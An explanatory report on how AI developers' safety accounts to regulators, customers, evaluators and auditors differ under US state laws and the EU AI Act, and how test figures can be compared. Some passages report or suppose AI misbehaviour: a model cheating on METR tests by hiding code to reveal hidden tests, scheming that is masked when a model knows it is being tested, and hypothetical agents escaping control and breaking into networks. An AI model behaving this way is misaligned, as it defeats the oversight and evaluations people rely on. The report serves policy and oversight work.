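# Consistency of AI developers' safety reporting to regulators, customers and auditors

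## Who is told what about a model's safety

A developer, the company that trains a large AI model, usually describes the model's safety to several audiences. It publishes a document for the public, sends filings to several governments, gives technical documentation to businesses that build products on the model, and gives outside testers access that other outsiders lack. If something goes wrong, it writes to regulators and perhaps to anyone harmed. Safety reporting is consistent when these descriptions agree about the same model and events.

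An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network. An incident is an event in which a model caused or nearly caused harm, or escaped its developer's control. An account is anything a developer tells someone about an evaluation or incident, whether in a statutory filing, an email, a contract document or testimony. The recipient is the party that receives the account.

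The two best-known accounts are public. A developer publishes a system card (or model card) with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer uses the framework to make commitments about its models in general, and readers can look in a particular model's system card for signs that the developer kept them.

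Developers report on a model's safety to regulators, who have to decide whether to step in. Customers need to know what the model is good for and where it fails. Outside evaluators test the model themselves, and auditors check whether the developer follows its own rules. An organisation harmed by an incident wants to know what happened on its own systems. Few of these recipients need the same document, and some details should not go to all of them. A full description of how testers got a model to attack a network is useful to a regulator but also to an attacker. Self-interest also makes the accounts vary, because a developer has different things to gain from selling a model to a bank and defending it before a regulator.

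### Four sets of legal duties

Most legal requirements to report on a model's safety come from three American states and the European Union. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an act that became law on 29 September 2025, covers "frontier developers", which it defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large" frontier developer and must meet additional requirements. The legislature said it passed the act because voluntary reporting had not been "consistent and sufficient" across companies.

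New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the model-testing organisation METR, describes it as quite similar to California's SB 53, apart from requiring faster incident reports and a more detailed safety framework. The wording of the two laws supports the second point. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of risks, whereas *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* also requires a large developer to keep a current disclosure statement on file with the state office that runs the scheme, which SB 53 does not. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the reported facts change materially.

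Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the core requirements are substantially the same as in the other two states and take effect on 1 January 2028. Summaries of the act differ on whether incident reporting begins a year earlier, so that date needs checking against the statute. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which produces another account.

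In the EU, the AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Kodama and Chen give the working threshold as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, so developers must file reports on some models in the EU but not in California. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers may sign, gives the details. Its safety and security chapter sets out the Model Report, which is the main account for regulators, and the rules for incident reports. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen put the start of enforcement in August 2026.

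| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release | Intended uses and restrictions; from large developers also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
| California: internal-use summary | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Summary of the assessment | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public-records requests |
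| California: incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, any link to internal use | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public-records requests |
| New York: incident report (from 2027) | Determination of, or reasonable belief in, a critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same four items as in California | State office; exempt from public-records requests |
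| New York: internal-use summary (from 2027) | As in California | Quarterly | Summary of the assessment | State office, in confidence |
| Illinois: incident report | Facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report of the incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Illinois: internal-use summary | As in California | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Summary of the assessment | Emergency management agency |
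| Illinois: audit report | Receipt of the yearly audit | 30 days | Redacted report with a summary | The public, the agency and the attorney general |
| EU: Model Report | Placing a systemic-risk model on the market | By that time; up to 15 business days later if an interim report goes in first | Evaluations and results, sample outputs, safeguards, reasons for accepting the risk | AI Office, almost unredacted; a summary for the public where necessary |
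| EU: serious incident report | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm; updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Harm, victims, chain of events, response; root cause later | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU: technical documentation (Annex XI) | Request from the authority | As the request specifies | Training, testing and evaluation results | AI Office and national authorities |
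| EU: customer documentation (Annex XII) | A business's intention to build the model into its own system | Kept current; extra information within 14 days of a request | Uses, formats, technical requirements, data | Those businesses |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois deadlines, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) covers the state's internal-use summaries. IRMI, an insurance-education publisher, reproduces the four items that New York requires in an incident report.

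California's scheme leaves a gap for powerful models that stay inside the company. The transparency report is due when a developer "deploys" a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. Lending the model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count, nor does use by the developer's own staff. The only regular account of an internal model is therefore the confidential summary submitted every three months, and there may be no public account to compare with it.

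### What counts as an incident, and from when

A regulator that compares two sets of incident filings has to start with the definitions, because they do not cover the same events. The State of California defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
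2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside any evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

"Catastrophic risk" in that list means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;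 or evading its developer's or user's control.

Under the European list, the deadline for an initial report depends on the type of harm. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines also apply when the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause.

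Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) breaks into another company's server and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $2 million. In Europe this looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. In California, the first and third definitions don't apply because nobody was injured, and the second probably doesn't because the damage is far too small. The fourth applies only if the agent also deceived its developer. The developer could therefore owe the AI Office a detailed report and owe California nothing, so an incident's absence from California's records is weak evidence that the developer concealed it.

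Even when an incident must be reported in every jurisdiction, different deadlines can lead to different accounts. Suppose that on 1 March 2028 an agent escapes its controls and breaks into a hospital's scheduling system, a patient is injured, and the developer learns all this the same day. Assume that the Illinois duties are in force by then, that New York and Illinois define the incident much as California does, and that the immediate danger is over. Reports to New York and Illinois are due on 4 March, the European report by 6 March, and California's by 16 March. If investigators find on 10 March that the agent had been inside the system for two weeks, a developer that used the full time everywhere would have an accurate report in California and out-of-date ones in the other three places, even if each was honest when filed.

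The reporting period also starts at different points in different states. California counts from discovery of the incident. New York's statute, as published by the State Senate, counts from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred". PolicyRisk, a legislation-tracking service, summarises the statute's alternative trigger as reasonable belief. A company might try to delay its determination by investigating carefully first, which is presumably why the alternative exists.

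The duty to correct an early report is also stricter under the EU Code than in California. Under the Code, a developer must update its report of an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and file a final version, with a root-cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also record in each report which of the required facts it does not yet have. The EU reports should therefore become more accurate over time. In California, a developer that learns more after its initial report "may file an amended report", so under the reporting section alone the report could remain as it was on day 15.

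In November 2025, the European Commission published a template for serious incident reports, with the stated aim of making reporting consistent (MLex, 2025). The template standardises what developers report to one authority, but not what the same developers report to state authorities in New York or California.

### Customers and regulators get different documents by law

The AI Act by design requires developers to give regulators and customers different accounts of a model. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documentation. The first, for the AI Office and national authorities on request, covers the model's training and testing process "and the results of its evaluation", and Annex XI lists its minimum content. The second is for businesses that want to build the model into their own AI systems,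 and Annex XII lists its minimum content. A model is exempt from both requirements if it is free and open-source, its weights, architecture and usage information are public, and it carries no systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires developers to give customers a description of the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the licence, the formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and information on the data used for training, testing and validation. It does not require evaluation results, so a developer could provide everything listed without telling customers how often the model failed a safety test.

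Article 53 also sets a wider standard, under which the customer documentation must give those businesses "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal obligations, subject to protections for trade secrets and other confidential information. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), customers can request additional information they need for that understanding, and a signatory must supply it within a reasonable time, no later than 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. A customer is unlikely to ask about a worrying test it has never heard of, so this procedure mainly helps customers that already suspect something.

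The same chapter obliges signatories to keep earlier versions of the model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Whenever a developer updates its Model Report, it must include a version number, a date and a log of changes. Both duties matter for consistency because a claim that was true of the March version of a model may be false of the June version, and without the old documents nobody can tell which version of the documentation a customer read.

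SB 53's disclosure provisions don't require a separate document for customers, who can read the public transparency report like anyone else. Customers who want more have to get it by contract. A bank with bargaining power could insist on prompt notice of incidents, test summaries under a non-disclosure agreement, or a warning before the developer changes model versions, but a small software firm on standard terms probably could not. These contracts bind only their parties and usually stay private, so two customers of the same model can receive quite different information about it and have no easy way of finding out.

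Organisations harmed by an incident are in an even weaker position, because neither SB 53's incident provision nor the EU Code's requires the developer to tell them anything, although data-protection law or a contract may. Under SB 53, the developer reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and in emergencies to law enforcement or a public safety agency. The EU Code requires it to identify the victims to the AI Office. California's reporting mechanism is also open to the public, so an affected company can file its own account with the same office that holds the developer's.

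### What evaluators and auditors see

Outside evaluators often see a different model from the one customers use. Kodama and Chen read the EU Code as saying that adequate access may include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) and versions with minimal guardrails. On their reading, the Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. This access is meant to show what the model could do if its safeguards failed. An evaluator can therefore report worrying results while the system card reports reassuring ones, and both can be correct.

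Evaluators work under confidentiality terms, which limit what the Code requires developers to share. A developer must attach any available reports by independent evaluators to its Model Report, but only so far as this "respects existing confidentiality (including commercial confidentiality) obligations" and leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. Read literally, this clause could allow a non-disclosure agreement between developer and evaluator to keep the evaluator's own report from the regulator, even though the developer may redact almost nothing else. The Model Report must also contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so the regulator should still get the numbers, though in the developer's words. It would miss the evaluator's framing and doubts, which is often where two accounts of the same test differ.

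Audit reports also exist in different versions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, another law firm summary, a developer in Illinois keeps the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, while a redacted copy goes to the public and the state. The regulator and the public therefore initially see the same text. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office receives a nearly complete Model Report, while the public receives a summary or, in some cases, nothing.

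### What a developer may leave out

All four regimes allow developers to withhold information, on broadly similar grounds. Under SB 53, a developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the removed text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something was removed and roughly why, and an investigator can ask for the removed text.

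The EU Code lets developers redact the Model Report they send to the AI Office only where national security laws require it. Incident reports may omit information that other Union law protects. The rules for public disclosure are looser. A signatory publishes a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove material to protect commercially sensitive information or keep safeguards effective. It doesn't have to publish anything if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The provision on public summaries doesn't require the developer to mark what it removed.

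Most omissions are not redactions, so these rules do not cover them. SB 53 requires *summaries* of risk assessments and of their results. A developer that runs forty tests and describes six has redacted nothing, so it does not have to explain the omission, and readers see no sign that anything is missing. This makes comparing accounts harder than it is when a redaction is marked and explained. California does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a selective summary can consist entirely of true sentences.

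The duty summaries and statutes above contain no general rule that a developer's accounts must be identical, though several provisions encourage reuse. California accepts a system card as the transparency report if it contains the required information, and the EU Code lets signatories refer to reports that the AI Office already has. The closest thing to a requirement for identical accounts is a narrow rule in New York. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the legislation, a developer that chooses to follow an approved federal reporting standard must send the state office the same reports at the same time. Elsewhere, accounts are expected to differ, and requiring identical documents would probably do harm because a version suitable for every audience would contain the least information.

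A difference in detail, redaction or timing is a *permitted difference* if the rules allow it and, more importantly, it leaves no recipient with a false belief about something that matters to them.

### One test result in four documents

What a developer reports about a model's safety can depend heavily on who receives the report. Suppose a developer tests its model on 40 simulated company networks, with five attempts to break into each, or 200 in all. The model succeeds 62 times (31%) with its safeguards switched off and 6 times (3%) with the safeguards that the developer ships.

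- **The system card**, for the public, gives the 3% figure and the developer's conclusion that the risk is below the threshold in its safety framework. A note explains that the developer has removed the names of the attack techniques for reasons of public safety.
- **The Model Report**, for the AI Office, gives both figures, the number of attempts, the scoring method, a comparison with human experts and at least five randomly chosen transcripts. It also states the conditions under which the developer's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold.
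- **The customer documentation** gives no figure. It covers input formats and the licence, and includes a use policy that forbids attacks on other people's networks.
- **The outside evaluator's report**, under a confidentiality agreement, records 9 successes in 20 attempts, or 45%, on a version without safeguards and with a longer time limit.

One account of the capability gives a figure of 3%, another gives 31% alongside 3%, a third gives no figure, and a fourth gives 45%. These accounts don't contradict each other, because each figure applies to different conditions. For a customer that builds a recipe app on the standard model, leaving out the 31% figure is harmless, and the difference in reporting is permitted.

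Suppose instead that the customer is a security firm, and the developer has agreed to supply the model with most of its cyber safeguards removed. The firm receives exactly the same documentation as the customer in the first case, reads the same public system card, and plans its own precautions around a success rate of 3%. Everything it has read is true, but that rate is off by a factor of about ten for the version it bought. This is a *misleading omission*, an accurate account that leaves out a fact that would change what its recipient concludes or does.

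## Putting test results into comparable form

The rates of 3%, 31% and 45% in the last example seem to conflict until someone writes down the conditions behind each. A real comparison may involve dozens of figures scattered over system cards, filings, blog posts and emails. A claim register is a table that keeps track of them, with a row for each claim recording who made it, to whom, on what date, about which version of the model and under what test conditions. A sentence such as "the model succeeded in 3% of attempts, which is below our threshold" needs two rows, because the rate could be right and the comparison with the threshold wrong.

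Seven fields describe the test itself. Each one prevents a particular false alarm, in which two honest figures look like a contradiction.

| Field | Typical entry | False alarm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or checkpoint (a saved state of the model) | "Checkpoint of 7 April" | The developer seems to have changed its story, when it has changed the model |
| Safeguards on or off | "Refusal training on, cyber filter off" | A low rate for the product and a high rate for the bare model look like rival answers to one question |
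| Tools and software around the model | "Command line, no web access, limit of 100 million tokens" | Better memory or a larger budget makes an earlier result look understated |
| Number of attempts | "10 per version" | Ordinary luck looks like a real change |
| Scoring rule | "Cheating counts as failure" | One set of runs, scored in two ways, looks like two conflicting experiments |
| Test date | "12–19 March, published 2 May" | A figure that was right in March looks false in June |
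| Who ran it | "Outside evaluator, under a non-disclosure agreement" | The developer seems to contradict itself, when two organisations ran separate experiments |

(Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, so a token limit works roughly like a time limit.)

The number of attempts and the scoring rule are easy to confuse. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network on 10% of single tries. If the tries are independent, it has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen. Both numbers describe the same ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes both kinds of score in its appendix. OpenAI's results on its own simulated networks give the chance of at least one success in sixteen tries, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) averages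 over single tries in its hacking challenges.

Scores can also change when the model hasn't. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from several testing organisations. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and adding missing tools frequently raised performance by more than 10%. A developer that fixes its test and publishes the new score will appear to contradict its earlier score.

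Many cells will stay empty because the account doesn't give the detail. Evaluation Cards, a project that turns published test results into structured records, treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". That is a harsh reading for a register that may be used in a dispute, since people can also leave details out by mistake. Marking these cells "Not disclosed" is enough, and it shows the reader what to ask for.

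The wording of the claim should be no broader than the test. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so "the model deceived users in 5% of test conversations" and "the model deceives users 5% of the time" belong in separate rows. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer measures a 5% rate of scheming and claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If the test setting suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the measurement was accurate.

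### Three time horizons from one set of runs

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

All three figures come from the same tests. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code describing the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

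Discarding the cheating attempts made METR's estimate much less certain, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The 71-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Even the standard estimate has an interval of 5 to 40 hours.

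A developer could report 11.3 hours to a regulator and 270 hours to a customer, and cite METR correctly both times. If the register includes the scoring rule, readers can see that the two rows describe the same runs. The rows should also include METR's conclusion that none of the three numbers is a robust measurement. METR did conclude that the model falls short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

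The "who ran it" field needs more than a name here. A fair entry would be "Outside test, publication subject to the developer's approval." METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says that it understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed no conclusions because of it, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

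### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it the game, carries out its moves and manages what it can remember. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

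ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off, as OpenAI designed its models to work. The effect is large, and OpenAI had already measured it on an older model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), from July, the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. A register of these results looks like this:

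| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private (probably) | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with both changes | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% in the same row. A footnote says that OpenAI ran Astra with a harness that "changes two settings", but doesn't mention that Sol's figure comes from a different harness. Anyone comparing the two figures would conclude that Astra scores about thirteen times as high as Sol. In the Standard harness the ratio is about eight, which is still a very large gain. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely the mismatched comparison spread, including in TNW's own launch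 coverage.

Astra's two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% comes from the maximum setting and the 99.9% from "high". The difference in effort matters little, because Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter at maximum effort, but a reader has to look up the matching row to learn this.

Which harness is appropriate depends on who will use the result. A customer who will use the model through OpenAI's products, which have both features on, learns more from the adapter figure, while a regulator comparing several developers' models needs the Standard one.

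### Three successes in ten, then six

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 completions in 10 attempts.

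AISI stated that the May figure belongs to a newer checkpoint, so the version field resolves the apparent contradiction. The field also helps show which model each reader had. According to Epoch AI, companies in Anthropic's early-access programme received the stronger version on 7 April, so AISI's first post described a weaker model than the one they were using. Epoch AI attributes part of the public argument over whether Mythos Preview was really better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to confusion between the versions, because some people were relying on tests of the earlier checkpoint.

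With only ten attempts, however, the gap between 3 and 6 could be luck. A short series of runs rarely matches a model's true success rate exactly, just as ten tosses of a fair coin often give three or four heads. Statisticians call this sampling error. Three successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

Fisher's exact test measures how surprising such a gap would be if the two versions were equally good. Across both versions, 9 of the 20 runs succeeded. If the version made no difference, all 167,960 ways of distributing those 9 successes among the 20 runs would be equally likely. In 105,840 of them, the successes split 4–5 between the versions, in either direction. In the remaining 62,120, the split is 3–6 or more uneven. Dividing 62,120 by 167,960 gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.37. Two equally good versions would therefore show a gap at least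 this large in more than a third of such comparisons.

With 100 runs each, the same success rates (30 and 60 successes) give a *p*-value below 0.001, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference. The register therefore needs the number of attempts as well as the percentage.

With a *p*-value of 0.37, these 20 runs don't show whether the two checkpoints differ or are equally good. Other evidence suggests a real improvement. The newer checkpoint finished AISI's second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it scored well above the earlier one on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. The average number of steps completed would be more informative than a count of complete attacks, because runs that fail at step 2 and step 31 both count as zero.

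AISI's results for GPT-5.5 also differ slightly between sources. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gave AISI's first result as 2 in 10, while the May post gives 3 in 10. The difference is worthless as evidence about the model's ability (Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of 1, the highest possible), but it still needs an explanation because a count of completed runs shouldn't change by itself. AISI may have run the model again or rescored an old run, but the May post explains only the change of checkpoint for Mythos.

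### What the arithmetic can show about honesty

Fisher's test can show whether chance could plausibly explain the gap between two counts, but it assumes that both counts are complete, which is often in doubt. Suppose a model's true success rate is 45%, and its developer runs five batches of ten attempts but reports only the lowest result. A single batch has a 27% chance of showing 3 or fewer successes, and five batches have a 79% chance of including at least one such batch. If the developer published "3 in 10", the figure would be accurate for that batch, but no calculation on the published numbers could reveal the other 40 attempts. An investigator would need the logs of every run to find them.

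A very small *p*-value means that something besides luck probably differs between the two sets of runs, such as the checkpoint, the token limit or the harness. It doesn't prove that the developer lied, because the developer may have disclosed the change or forgotten to. Someone who compares hundreds of pairs will also find a few small *p*-values by chance. The test is best used to decide which gaps to ask the developer about. Whether the answer reveals a contradiction is a separate judgement that depends on what each recipient was entitled to believe.

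### Results before and after safeguards

The safeguards field deserves the most care, because a difference in safeguards can create a large and real gap between two results. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers must report results from both before and after adding safeguards. A low rate after safeguards could mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but refuses to use it. If it has the skill, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) or theft of the weights would make it dangerous.

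They demonstrated the point on four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge scores alone would have made the two look equally risky. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied less than 15% of the time but scored 55% and 45% on knowledge, so the compliance rates alone would not have distinguished them from o1.

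Suppose the developer of the model discussed earlier, which breaks into 31% of simulated networks without safeguards and 3% with them, reports only the 3% figure to the regulator and only the 31% figure to a security firm buying the standard product. The regulator would underestimate the damage that would follow if the safeguards failed, and the firm would be paying for a skill that the safeguards mostly block.

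Swapping the figures doesn't help, because a regulator that hears only the 31% figure may restrict a product that users can rarely do harm with, and a firm that hears only the 3% figure may not prepare for a jailbreak. Both figures are true either way, so someone who checks each account separately will find nothing wrong. The developer can easily fix this by giving both recipients both figures and labeling each one.

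OpenAI's launch page for Astra reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra was tested without the product's safeguards, and the version OpenAI launched refuses to write such attacks, even as a demonstration. The page's text discloses both facts, but the 100% in its results table has no note about safeguards, and people are more likely to copy the table than the text.

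Listing safeguards as "on" or "off" is often too coarse. METR tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's use of "helpful-only" versions of Mythos Preview in several tests, and Bowen and colleagues complain that Anthropic never clearly defined the "low-refusal" versions of its older models. These labels may not mean the same thing, so the register should name the safeguards that the testers removed. It should also record how they scored refusals, because Kirgis and colleagues found tests that count a refusal as a failure, which makes a cautious model look incapable.

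### How much of the register developers fill in

A reader can complete a row only if the developer publishes the details. The most specific standard for reporting them is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, though its designers expect it to extend easily to other fields such as cybersecurity. Its criteria apply only to the quality of the reporting, so a developer can meet all of them by fully describing a poor test.

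STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test relates to, and what result would rule the danger in or out.
- **Test construction and scoring:** the number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers.
- **Elicitation** (the effort to draw out a model's full ability): the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts and tools.
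- **Performance:** average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how human experts did, or why the developer made no such comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and any notable disagreement about it.

These criteria supply most of the register's fields. The summary checklist has no line for the test date or for who ran the test, so those have to come from elsewhere. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

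*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. Because some criteria are alternatives to each other, the total is 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by at least one card, including 8 that were met fully by at least one. No card met the other 7, even partly. No developer printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation or specified what would prove its conclusion wrong.

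Reporting on individual tests scored worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose these documents because they were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical system card was probably worse. Developers may have improved their reporting since.

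Missing details about how a test was run can hide a real difference between models as well as create a false one. The o3 system card gives o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of practical virology. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, used its own recommended format, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A regulator who read only the system card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

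Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* finds that 78% of the published results in its collection, which covers all kinds of tests, leave at least one setup item undisclosed. The items most often missing are the limit on the length of the model's output (77%) and the settings that control how the model chooses each word (76%).

Developers could spare their readers some of this work by writing one full account and deriving the others from it. Delaney and colleagues propose this for the reports on internal use that California and New York require and the EU Code arguably covers. Their template is meant to satisfy all three, and it puts the details of defences against malicious staff in a confidential annex for regulators. A figure that appears in several filings would come from a single row, with the same conditions attached.

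## Deciding whether two accounts contradict each other

Filling in the register and allowing for sampling error will explain many of the gaps between two figures. The remaining pairs need a strict test for contradiction. Two claims directly contradict each other if they concern the same model or event, at the same time and under the same conditions, use words in the same sense, and cannot both be true. For example, "the agent copied patient files on 1 March" contradicts "the agent copied nothing on 1 March". It does not contradict "the agent did no lasting damage", because an agent can copy files without damaging anything.

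When comparing two claims, the relevant time is the one each claim describes, not the date the developer made it. Suppose a developer writes on 4 March that an agent first entered a network on 1 March, then writes on 16 March that it first entered on 15 February. These statements contradict each other because they give different dates for the same event.

When two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which, and both may be false. For example, a developer might report a 3% success rate to a regulator and 31% to a customer for the same runs, when the logs show 12%.

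Cautious wording often prevents a contradiction. "We have no evidence that the agent copied customer data" can be true even if the agent did copy it, provided nobody at the company has checked the right logs. To prove such a claim false, an investigator has to show that the developer had such evidence when it made the claim.

Comparing accounts only in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose a developer tells an auditor that it logged every command its agent ran, tells a regulator that the log holds 400 commands, and tells the affected company that the agent ran 650. Any two of these statements could be true together, but not all three.

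### Six possible findings

Direct contradiction is the narrowest of six findings that a reader can reach about a pair of accounts.

| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | The two claims cannot both be true | A developer tells a regulator that a filter was on during a set of test runs, and tells a customer that it was off during the same runs |
| Misleading omission | The account is true but leaves out a fact that would change what its recipient concludes or does | A hospital learns that the model passed 50 privacy tests, but not that it failed the only one with medical records |
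| Outdated statement | The claim was true or reasonable when made, and the developer didn't correct it after learning otherwise | "No customer data left our systems" is still on the website a month after investigators found a copied file |
| Differing judgements | People draw different conclusions from the same evidence | The developer thinks a 31% success rate is below its danger threshold, and an outside evaluator thinks it is above |
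| Departure from a stated policy | The developer's conduct doesn't fit a policy that was in force | A developer promises an outside test before every release, then releases a model without one |
| Permitted difference | The rules allow the difference, and it leaves nobody with a false belief that matters to them | The regulator gets the names of attack techniques, and the public gets a marked redaction |

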